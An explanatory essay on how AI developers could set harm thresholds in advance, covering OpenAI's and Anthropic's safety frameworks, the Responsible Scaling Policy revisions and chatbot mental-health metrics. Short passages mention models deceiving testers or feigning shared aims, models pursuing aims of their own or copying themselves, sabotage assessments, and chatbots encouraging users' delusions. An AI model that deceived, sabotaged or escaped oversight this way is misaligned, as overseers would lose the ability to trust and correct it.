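# How much harm should make an AI developer change course, and how to set the threshold in advance

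## What a harm threshold is and why AI developers are asked for one

A harm threshold is an amount of observed harm at which a company has said it will act, or at which a law requires it to act. Companies already withdraw physical products from sale after enough burns or brake failures. Thresholds matter for artificial intelligence because companies start selling large AI models before anyone knows all the harm the models can do, and correct them while people are using them. A company that works this way should expect some harm. The open questions are how much harm should make it withdraw a product, restrict it or change its strategy, and whether anyone can name that amount before launch.

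### Iterative deployment

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this practice iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in early 2025, explains the company's reasoning. OpenAI used to picture artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans) as a single moment when toy systems would turn into world-changing ones. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It also argues that gradual release gives society time to adapt, and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

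There are good reasons for this approach. No laboratory can reproduce what happens when millions of people use a chatbot for purposes its makers never thought of, and it is better to find flaws while systems are still weak.

When somebody is harmed, a company that follows the policy finds the cause, ships a fix and applies the lesson to the next model, and it takes this as a sign that the policy is working. This could happen a hundred times, with worse injuries each time, and the company would still see each round as learning. Unless the company has said beforehand how much harm would count against the policy, it is hard to see what observation could count against it.

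OpenAI accepts that such a point could come. In February 2023, it wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment could shift, and that it would then "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". In the 2025 post, it wrote that a model's risks might become "unacceptable even relative to benefits", in which case it might test in secure settings, limit access to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. Neither post specifies how much harm would trigger these changes. The blog Astral Codex Ten, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared the 2023 post to an oil company's promise to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. This is a little unfair, since OpenAI also wrote that it was already becoming more cautious. But the comparison points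 to a real weakness, because whoever makes such a promise also decides when its condition has been met.

In the same 2023 post, OpenAI also called for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or "pull a model from production use". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, argued in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that without thresholds fixed in advance, safety decisions become ad hoc and outsiders have no standard to hold a developer to.

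### Three kinds of threshold

Most of the thresholds that AI companies publish concern something other than observed harm, so it helps to keep three kinds apart.

- A **harm threshold** is about what has already happened. A maker of kettles that promises a recall after thirty serious burns in three months has set one.
- A **risk threshold** is the highest probability of a harm of a given size that someone is willing to accept. Aviation regulators use them, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, when they cap the probability of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight.
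- A **capability threshold** is a level of ability in a model at which extra safeguards or a halt are due, whether or not any harm has occurred. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the document that governs how it handles the gravest risks, OpenAI draws one such line at a model that can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021.

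The Forum's brief covers two more kinds of threshold. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model, and serve at best as a first filter. Outcome-based thresholds sound like harm thresholds, but the developer applies them before the outcome occurs. It names an intolerable outcome, then tests whether its model could uniquely enable someone to bring it about.

Capability thresholds are the most common kind in company frameworks, and the Frontier Model Forum explains this as a compromise. A risk threshold would guide decisions most directly, but nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably, because there is little historical data, failures may be of a new kind, and the interactions between a model and society are hard to predict. Developers can at least test a model's abilities, which indicate danger better than the size of its training run does.

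A second reason, unrelated to measurement, is that some harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are too serious for a company to wait until they happen before acting. OpenAI notes in a footnote that some safeguards must guard against harms "that have never been realized".

This choice makes it easy to miss harms that build up slowly among ordinary users. OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. A chatbot that contributed to one death a week would take more than 38 years to reach two thousand deaths. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May of that year to meet Californian and European law, has a much lower threshold. It covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses,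 but these must arise from "a single incident", and fifty-one deaths after fifty-one separate conversations would not obviously count as one.

To measure a model's capabilities, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could extract. These tests reveal little about how the ordinary version affects a lonely person who talks to it every night. The Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release.

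OpenAI tracks a capability in its framework only if the harm would be, among other things, "instantaneous or irremediable", and in 2025 it removed persuasion. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political use and investigations of misuse. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find no technical ground for the exclusion except the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion. He agreed that a harm people can deal with after it starts needs less preparation, but objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once under way.

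Even if he is wrong about that, the criterion is incomplete. It excludes slow, reversible harms on the assumption that someone will notice and correct them, but that person needs a harm threshold to know when to act. In its 2026 framework, OpenAI writes that manipulation may be best handled by monitoring after release, but it sets no level at which the monitoring should lead to a withdrawal. It does state that its wider safety work covers many harms below the "severe" bar, but it has not set a threshold amount for those harms in either framework.

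The preference for capability thresholds continues. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (Anews, 30 November 2026) reports a proposal for industry-wide limits by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president. The proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, suggests capability thresholds based largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that it can still monitor its model. The scheme does not take harm to users into account.

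### The parts of a decision rule

A complete decision rule has seven parts, which are easier to see in an invented product recall than in an AI system. Suppose a company has sold 500,000 kettles of a new model, and some customers report that the lid opens while they pour. A threshold of "thirty burns" would be incomplete because it doesn't specify which burns count, over what period, or who does what about them.

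| Part | What it settles | The kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What the company counts | Burns that needed a doctor, after the lid opened during pouring |
| Baseline | The harm to expect anyway | 10 in three months, going by the earlier model |
| Threshold | The amount that triggers action | 30 |
| Time window | The period of the count | Any three months in a row |
| Response | What the company then does | It stops sales and recalls the model |
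| Decision-maker | Who orders it | The head of product safety, who does not need the sales department's consent |
| Condition for resuming | When sales may start again | A new lid stays shut through 10,000 pours at an outside laboratory |

At the threshold, there are 20 more burns than the baseline. These 20 burns are the excess harm, the part attributed to the new kettle.

The rule needs every one of these parts. Without the time window, a kettle no worse than its predecessor would reach thirty burns in nine months, and the company would recall an ordinary product. Without the baseline, nobody could tell whether thirty is a lot, since people scald themselves with every kettle. If the rule names no decision-maker, reports of burns will accumulate while departments argue. And without a condition for resuming sales, the company will be tempted to start selling again when press coverage fades.

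The kettle is an easy case because every unit is the same, the injury is visible, and the lid clearly caused it. A chatbot is harder because it may change several times within one window, and its users' problems usually have other causes as well.

Still, AI companies are familiar with this form. OpenAI has filled in most of it for capabilities. It measures them with evaluations, uses the tools of 2021 as the baseline for biological and chemical help, and describes the capability levels that serve as thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the company must have safeguards in place before going ahead. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Promises of this kind are called if-then commitments, and Anthropic, a rival developer, built its Responsible Scaling Policy on them. OpenAI's plan for incidents after release, in the *Frontier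 Governance Framework*, is much thinner. The company may learn of an incident through user complaints, automated monitoring or the press. It then judges the severity, investigates, fixes the problem and, "if needed", holds a retrospective. The published version contains no threshold or time window.

### Repair, withdrawal and change of course

A company can respond to harm by repairing the product, withdrawing it or changing course. A repair alters the product but leaves it on the market. The kettle gets a stiffer lid, or the chatbot gets a better filter or some retraining. A withdrawal takes the product off the market, either for good or until it meets the condition for resuming. In a rollback, which is one form of withdrawal, a company replaces a released model with its earlier version. A change of course goes further and alters what the company builds, releases or trains at all. The kettle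 maker might start testing every new design in a hundred homes before selling it, instead of relying on customers to find the faults. An AI developer might give up wide release for a whole class of systems, or stop training, as OpenAI did for a time with its most capable models in September 2026.

Only the last of these puts iterative deployment itself in question. The policy consists of making repairs, and a company can withdraw one model and keep releasing others as before. So a company could respond promptly to every incident for years without asking whether its way of releasing products is sound. If a firm recalls five kettle models in five years, each for a different fault, something is probably wrong with how it designs kettles, though no single recall would show it. A threshold for a change of course therefore needs a measure that covers multiple products, such as the number of withdrawals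 in two years or the total harm users suffered before the fixes arrived.

If a model's capabilities reach the level that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* calls Critical, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The framework has no equivalent rule for observed harm. Its general guidance is that the Safety Advisory Group should recommend actions that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. This is sensible advice for making repairs, but it gives little help in recognising when repairs are no longer enough.

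### The dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, people argued publicly about how much caution is due before any harm appears. The argument concerned GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced six years earlier. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company declined to publish the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller version. It then released larger versions in stages. By the time of its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. It released the largest version last, with *GPT-2 1.5B release*. Others had released larger models in the meantime, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a full staged release.

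In its 2025 post on safety and alignment, OpenAI attributed this episode to its older view that AGI would arrive suddenly, which it said had led people to treat the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, who had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions and later led the company's policy research, objected sharply, as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the release had been incremental, with lessons shared at each step, and so was fully consistent with iterative deployment. He said none of the caution had rested on a belief in sudden AGI. He worried that the new account set a burden of proof under which developers would keep shipping unless they had "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

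The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of the history, since they describe a staged release and give concern about misuse as the reason. His reading of the company's intentions is less certain, because the same 2025 post contains the sentence "The best time to act is before risks fully materialize", which is hard to reconcile with a demand for overwhelming evidence.

The outcome cannot show whether OpenAI's caution was excessive. If a company holds a model back and little harm follows, the model may have been harmless or the delay may have helped. Many researchers at the time thought OpenAI's fears were overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, but Brundage recalled security experts who thanked the company.

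The main question is how much one release can teach a developer about the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and small changes between them, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, said that gradual release can also expose the public to harmful behaviour before the developer has dealt with it. If they are right, a harm threshold suits products whose faults first show up in small numbers, and a developer facing a large jump in ability should provide some evidence of safety beforehand. OpenAI has since moved some way towards that position. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in September 2026, that developers should have to produce structured safety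 documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

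## The case for and against fixing the rule before launch

A developer that waited until harm appeared to set the threshold would know what kind of harm it faced, how many people used the product and what would be lost by withdrawing it. Before launch it can only guess at these things. So anyone who wants to fix the rule early has to explain why the developer would make a worse decision later, with better information.

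The usual reason given for fixing the rule before launch is that the company itself will have changed by the time the rule applies. Precommitment means binding oneself now to an action one may not want to take later. The Common Reader's *Enticing Our Better Angels* credits the economist Robert Strotz with coining the term in 1956, and separates hard commitments, which carry real economic penalties, from soft ones. The safety policies that AI companies adopt voluntarily are mostly soft, because a company that breaks one may lose trust but pays no fine.

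### Why a company may judge worse after launch

Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Jon Elster, a philosopher, wrote about people who can foresee that their own preferences will change. Elster's best-known example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew that their song would make him steer towards them, so he told his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders. A company's preferences can change similarly once its revenue depends on a product. Before launch, the kettle maker gives up little by promising a recall after thirty burns. A year later the new model pays for a factory, and the same managers may sincerely think that thirty burns are acceptable for 500,000 useful kettles. If this is the danger, the rule has to be hard to undo, because the people in charge will want to undo it.

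In the 1970s, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to split research money between two divisions of an invented company, then told some of them that the division they had favoured was doing badly. Students who had made the first choice gave the failing division more money in the next round than students who had inherited it. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. It depends on who made the original decision, so a company can reduce it by giving the power to withdraw a product to someone who did not approve the launch. Setting a threshold in advance also helps, because the company decides what counts as failure before anyone has a choice to defend.

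Standards can also slip when no money is at stake and nobody has a position to defend. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas damage the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The shuttle came home each time, and the people responsible came to accept the damage as normal, until a seal failed on a cold morning and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. Each decision looked reasonable compared with the one before it. A written threshold makes people compare the latest flight with the original standard instead. Even a non-binding threshold would help, provided it is dated and someone rereads it.

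A fixed rule also gives people outside the company the standard that the Frontier Model Forum wanted them to have. Michael, in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment*, writes that commitments make people's behaviour predictable and make others willing to rely on them. Outsiders can check whether a company has followed its rule only if they can see the count of harms. If the kettle maker promises a recall at thirty burns, a hospital that has treated thirty-four people can tell whether it kept its word.

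None of this research was about AI companies, and the evidence on how well commitments work is mixed even for individuals. Innovations for Poverty Action, which tests anti-poverty programmes, suggests that commitments may work better for maintaining a good situation than for achieving something new. If that is also true of companies, a promise to keep harm below its present level is more likely to succeed than a promise to reach a level of safety nobody has reached yet.

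### If-then commitments

The best-known form of precommitment in AI is the if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute for international affairs.

His main example starts with a model whose advice could give someone with a college education, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, a substantial chance (say, more than 10 percent) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer promises to release such a model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get this advice, and to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. Until the developer can do this, it will neither release nor keep the model.

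Karnofsky saw several advantages in fixing the rule in advance. People who think a model will reach the threshold in a year and people who think none ever will can accept the same promise, because the sceptics expect it to require little more than some testing. Test designers know what to look for, and security teams can plan backwards from the date the company expects to reach the threshold. Regulators can later copy whatever has proved practical.

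He wrote that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, so the scheme would need regulation in the long run. In the meantime, a company could include an escape clause in its promise, releasing it if a rival that ignored such commitments came close to building a more capable model.

Karnofsky also thought that if-then commitments suit some risks badly, especially those that build up over many small incidents. These may be too hard to anticipate, and it may be best to notice them and react. Much of the harm that chatbots do to their users is probably of this kind, so his reservation counts against harm thresholds in particular. It is a convincing reason to doubt that a developer can choose the right measure in advance, since a kettle maker that counts only burns will miss lead that leaches from the steel. It is a less convincing reason to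 avoid setting a number in advance, because the company can promise to act on thirty serious burns from any cause without foreseeing a faulty lid.

### What can go wrong with an early rule

People who set a number before they know enough may get it wrong. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a small example. The first version, from 2023, required the company to test its models every three months and to build a sixfold margin of scale into the tests as an early warning. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it finished one round of tests three days late and that its methods could not give confident predictions about the margin. It lengthened the interval to six months, saying that rushing made the tests worse.

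Three days hardly matter, and the reasoning is plausible. But the company broke its own rule and then relaxed it, and an outsider couldn't tell whether it did so for good reasons or just for its own convenience.

If reaching the trigger is costly, the company also has a reason not to find that it has reached it. If the thirtieth burn means a recall that costs millions, many people at the kettle maker will want to find that the thirtieth customer didn't really need a doctor. Without anyone lying, the company can set aside doubtful cases, stop asking hospitals for figures, or define the injury more narrowly. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, report that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have meant very costly precautions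 or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it, and the public might have got a misleading picture of the risk.

A threshold set in advance can still leave the developer room for judgement, as Anthropic's did in February 2026. Under the company's rules at the time, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue aims of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic was therefore judging whether its own model had triggered a requirement that Anthropic would have to meet. This does not prove that it shaded its finding, and it published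 a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway.

A company's written threshold may also be used against it in court. If the kettle maker has written that thirty burns call for a recall, an injured customer's lawyer will ask why it kept selling kettles after the thirty-first, so its own lawyers may advise it to write nothing. It is hard to establish how much this fear influences AI companies. The nearest legal scholarship is about contracts. Nobody intends to keep a promise in all circumstances, but Klass argues in *A Conditional Intent to Perform* that someone who makes a contractual promise while hiding certain conditions on the intention to keep it should be liable for fraud. A published safety policy is not usually a contract, so this applies only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a company is safer stating its exceptions openly than making a sweeping promise with undisclosed ones.

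Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53, California's law on the most advanced models, in documents separate from its voluntary policy. It says this keeps the policy focused on the gravest risks. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the separate framework is weaker and has no binding provisions on the models Anthropic uses internally. Anthropic could have separated the documents to limit its legal exposure, but it could also have done so for the reason it gives.

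The last objection is that a firm that stops alone may lose customers, revenue and researchers to firms that carry on. If those firms are less careful, its restraint could increase the total harm. Anthropic gave this as the main reason for its 2026 revision.

### Anthropic's promise and its revision

Anthropic's 2023 policy defined a series of AI Safety Levels, modelled loosely on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, and attached precautions to each. The company committed itself to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to take the precautions, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without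 measures to keep the risk acceptable.

Anthropic's promise always included an exception, and Williams and Freund describe how it widened. In 2023, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was likely. From the second version on, it could lower its precautions if another developer passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It said it would then make the case to the US government for regulation.

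In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a smaller promise, which was to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It now considered this needlessly complex. In May it released Claude Opus 4 without meeting the old requirement. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* noted that the company's version page did not highlight the change, although a marked-up PDF on the same page discussed it.

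Version 3.0, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic removed the language implying it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, and that it stopped specifying precautions two levels ahead. They also report that it turned its own commitment to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from state-backed thieves into a recommendation for the whole industry.

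Anthropic kept the precautions it already had in place, which it calls ASL-3, and introduced two kinds of public document. Every three to six months, it assesses the overall risk of its models in a Risk Report and explains why it is going ahead. It also lists safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, but says they are not hard commitments. Anthropic thus stopped promising precautions it had not yet achieved while still promising to maintain existing ones, much as the research on individuals would suggest.

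Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in effect since 8 July. It contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and two of them can require a delay.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | As needed, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
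| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | As needed, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A model meets the high bar for "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

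These conditions leave many cases uncovered. If one careless rival is close behind, for example, Anthropic has no duty to delay, because it is neither safely ahead nor surrounded by careful competitors. A pause would also put it at the greatest disadvantage in this situation. The company writes that it remains free to pause when the conditions aren't met and would strongly consider doing so. None of the conditions refers to harm that has already happened.

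Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if the careful ones pause, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then and led the rewrite, gave further reasons. He said that the higher thresholds had created the wrong incentives, the strongest kind of security was not currently possible for anyone, and sufficient regulation did not look likely. According to thezvi's summary, he also thinks that companies do not yet know enough to choose binding commitments wisely, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. This lack of knowledge would count against binding commitments even if every company made the same ones.

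### Broken promise or honest correction

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to see it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own addition to the risk was small even when it was not. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. They preferred the third option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

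They also worried that a company could publish a report calling the risk too high and go ahead anyway, without attracting the kind of scrutiny that breaking a promise to pause would bring. Their other concern was that developers who had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken them without adding any transparency.

thezvi also thought an open retreat better than a silent one. But in his view a company that breaks a promise should pay a price for it, even when breaking it is the right decision. What remains, he wrote, is a set of statements of intent, and outsiders can only choose whether to trust Anthropic's leaders. He then made a commitment of his own: if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at real cost to itself, he will say in public that he was wrong.

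Part of the disagreement was about whether Anthropic had made a promise at all. The policy had always allowed for revision, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound them to a mast. In an earlier exchange that thezvi quotes, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear", and scolded him for not having read them. After the revision, Hubinger said he had only meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

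Hubinger may well have meant that, but it is a poor defence of the policy as a precommitment, because a commitment that a company can change whenever it likes is not binding. Williams and Freund, who broadly accept the reasons for the revision, agree that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Habryka held that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should still hold the company to account for having made it. These views are compatible, because people had supported Anthropic or gone to work there partly because of what they understood it to have promised, and they lost out when it abandoned the promise.

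In exchange, Anthropic mostly offers disclosure, and the early results are mixed. In August 2026, it revealed in a Risk Report that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The gap lasted eleven months, according to Constantin's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this and for downgrading one of its own earlier verdicts. But the public learned of the lapse only because Anthropic chose to look for it and report it. The Roadmap has a similar weakness. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company was almost three months early in meeting a goal for finding holes in its own safeguards, but Anthropic set that goal and judged whether it had met it.

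### Which objections a better rule could meet

The argument from competition applies to a rule that binds only one firm, and mainly to a rule about stopping development. Several people, including Anthropic's chief executive, have proposed laws that would bind every developer, which would answer much of the argument. The threshold would then come from outside the company, but it could be just as much of a commitment. Rothwell (2025), in a dissertation on constitutions, argues that real commitments need not be self-imposed.

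Even without a law, the argument hardly justifies keeping a harmful product on sale. If the kettle maker recalls its kettle, some customers will buy a rival's, but the recall still prevents burns unless the rival's kettle is just as dangerous. An AI developer that rolls back one chatbot keeps its researchers and its other models, and it falls behind its rivals much less than a developer that stops training.

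Stopping may not always cost as much as companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed its next model in November 2026, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). But Anthropic chose when to pause and for how long, and a pause forced by a preset trigger could cost much more.

The incentive not to find harm is harder to remove, because any rule with a serious consequence creates some of it. But its strength depends on who counts the harm and how suddenly the consequence takes effect. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, although the board and a separate trust must also approve when the argument rests largely on what competitors are doing. The kettle maker could have a hospital network count the burns. It could also take a cheap first step at fifteen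 burns, such as an outside inspection of the lid, so that much less would depend on the thirtieth. Removing the threshold would not solve the problem, because the fear of lawsuits and bad publicity would still give a company reasons not to look.

The fear that a written threshold could be used in court applies equally to anything else a company writes down, including its internal reports of injuries. A company that doesn't name a number may still have to explain to a judge why it kept selling after forty reports. If a law required every developer to publish a threshold, none would gain an advantage by staying silent.

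The remaining problem is ignorance, which affects every advance rule. Some thresholds will turn out to be wrong, so a company needs a way to revise them, but it should not be able to use revision to escape a threshold it is about to reach. For example, the kettle maker could announce that any change to its threshold takes effect after ninety days and does not apply to burns it has already counted. It could then learn from experience, but could not raise the limit from thirty burns to fifty in the week of the twenty-ninth.

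Anthropic's policy lacks this protection. The board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version with a record of the changes, but it may publish on the day the version takes effect. It has revised the policy four times since February 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two capability thresholds that changed after the previous report. Some of these revisions may well have been improvements. A waiting period would have made that easier to believe, because nobody could suspect that the company had changed a threshold just as a model was about to cross it.

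### Promises nobody wrote down

Most developers did not promise years ago how they would respond to observed harm, so their present conduct cannot be compared with such a promise. One proposed remedy is the retroactive if-then commitment, in which a developer does now whatever it would have promised to do several years ago. Someone writing in 2020 might have said that AI development should pause if a model appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its makers' aims. Models have since done things that look like this in tests, and development has continued. Under the proposal, developers would pause if a system looked potentially dangerous. Because nobody knows which precautions would be adequate, the pause would last until safety researchers agreed on some and the companies had put them in place.

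This exercise is useful because it makes slow changes in tolerance visible. People who got used to each new behaviour as it arrived may be surprised by how much they now accept that would have alarmed them six years ago. The engineers Vaughan studied might have had the same surprise if someone had asked them, before the first flight, how much damage to a seal they would accept.

The imaginary promise is weaker as evidence that standards have slipped. Whoever writes it already knows what happened, and will tend to remember the conditions that came true and forget those that did not. People may also have relaxed their standards for good reasons. A model that deceives a tester in an artificial scenario could turn out to be less dangerous than it sounded in 2020, and a company that had learned this would be right to change its mind.

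A written rule makes it easier to tell whether a developer changed its threshold because it learned something or because its standards drifted. In 2023, Anthropic treated a certain level of models' ability to copy themselves and survive on their own as a trigger for stricter safeguards. A year later, it reduced that level to a checkpoint, which prompts further tests, and explained that it no longer thought the ability at that level needed those safeguards. A critic can look up when the threshold changed, ask what Anthropic had learned in between, and check how close its models were to the threshold at the time.

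## Choosing which harm to count and what to compare it with

Suppose a company runs a chatbot with 100 million weekly users and wants to set a threshold for harm to their mental health. It has to choose which outcome to count, what to divide it by and whose reports to rely on. Then it has to estimate the baseline, since in any given week some of those 100 million people would become deluded or suicidal even if they never used a chatbot.

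### Which outcome to count

| Measure | What it makes visible | What it hides | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | The gravest harm, which a company can hardly define away | Everyone who suffers and survives | Months to years |
| Injuries, including suicide attempts and psychiatric emergencies | Serious harm in larger numbers | People who never see a doctor | Weeks to months |
| Complaints | Faults that nobody thought to test for | Users who have died, or who think nothing is wrong | Days |
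| Harmful replies | What the chatbot itself did | Whether anyone came to harm | Hours to days |
| Near misses | Dangers that ended well by luck or because somebody stepped in | Dangers that nobody noticed | Days |

Deaths are rare, so a count of them is slow to show a change in harm. The World Health Organization (WHO), in *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use*, reports signs that for each adult who dies by suicide, more than 20 others may attempt it. A company that could count attempts would have about 20 times as many events to learn from, although many people who attempt suicide never reach a hospital. Complaints arrive much sooner, but a user whose delusions the chatbot has encouraged may be delighted with it and so not complain.

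Harmful replies are the only outcome here that the company can observe directly, because it has the conversations. They are the natural measure for judging repairs, but some harm involves no harmful reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms that can develop even when a chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

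Near misses are the hardest to define. In May 2026, OpenAI introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that alerts a person of the user's choice if ChatGPT detects a serious risk to the user. A company could count these alerts as near misses, but a rise could mean that more users were in danger or only that more had turned the feature on. When NPR (2026) had a newcomer sign up for ChatGPT, nothing on the screen mentioned the feature, and OpenAI called adoption "good" without giving a number.

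Each measure fails in a different way, so a company would benefit from pairing a fast one with a slow one, such as a weekly count of harmful replies and a yearly count of psychiatric emergencies. If harmful replies fall but emergencies stay level, either the company has been counting the wrong replies or the replies were not causing the emergencies.

### What OpenAI counted in October 2025

The most widely quoted figures on chatbots and mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that in a given week, 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent showed signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group. At these rates, the invented chatbot would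 have 150,000 users a week showing explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent and 70,000 showing possible signs of psychosis or mania.

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts review its definitions, and ran a detection system on real conversations. Because the conversations are so rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose 100,000 of the 100 million users are planning suicide, and the detector catches 90 percent of them but also wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. It will flag 90,000 people correctly and almost 100,000 wrongly. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, compared it with testing for a rare disease, and warned that its estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. A company that based a threshold on such a figure would have to keep using the same version of the detector,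 because a new version could double the count without any change in the users.

Even a perfect detector would measure only distress among users, not harm caused by the product. Some of these people were suicidal before they opened the app, and the chatbot may have made them worse, helped them or made no difference. If it persuaded every one of them to call a friend, that week's figure would be the same, because their conversations would still be counted. If it became known as a kind listener, more people would confide in it and the figure would rise. The figure does show how many people a bad reply could hurt, and 150,000 a week is a good reason to care about what the chatbot says to them.

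OpenAI's post also contains figures on ChatGPT's own conduct, which are closer to a measure of harm. The company estimated that replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65 percent less often after an update, but it did not give the earlier rate. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about these topics, an automated grader rated 91 percent of the new model's replies as acceptable, against 77 percent for its predecessor. OpenAI had picked these conversations because models tended to fail on them, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. The result therefore does not mean that 9 percent of suicidal users get a bad answer. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time, so a small change in the count of harmful replies may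 reflect who rated them.

In September 2026, NPR was still using the 2025 data when it estimated that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Most of the newer numbers are test scores. OpenAI's recent models followed its safety policies in about 99 percent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86 percent for an earlier model, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. The figures from it in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* cover time spent, breaks and schoolwork.

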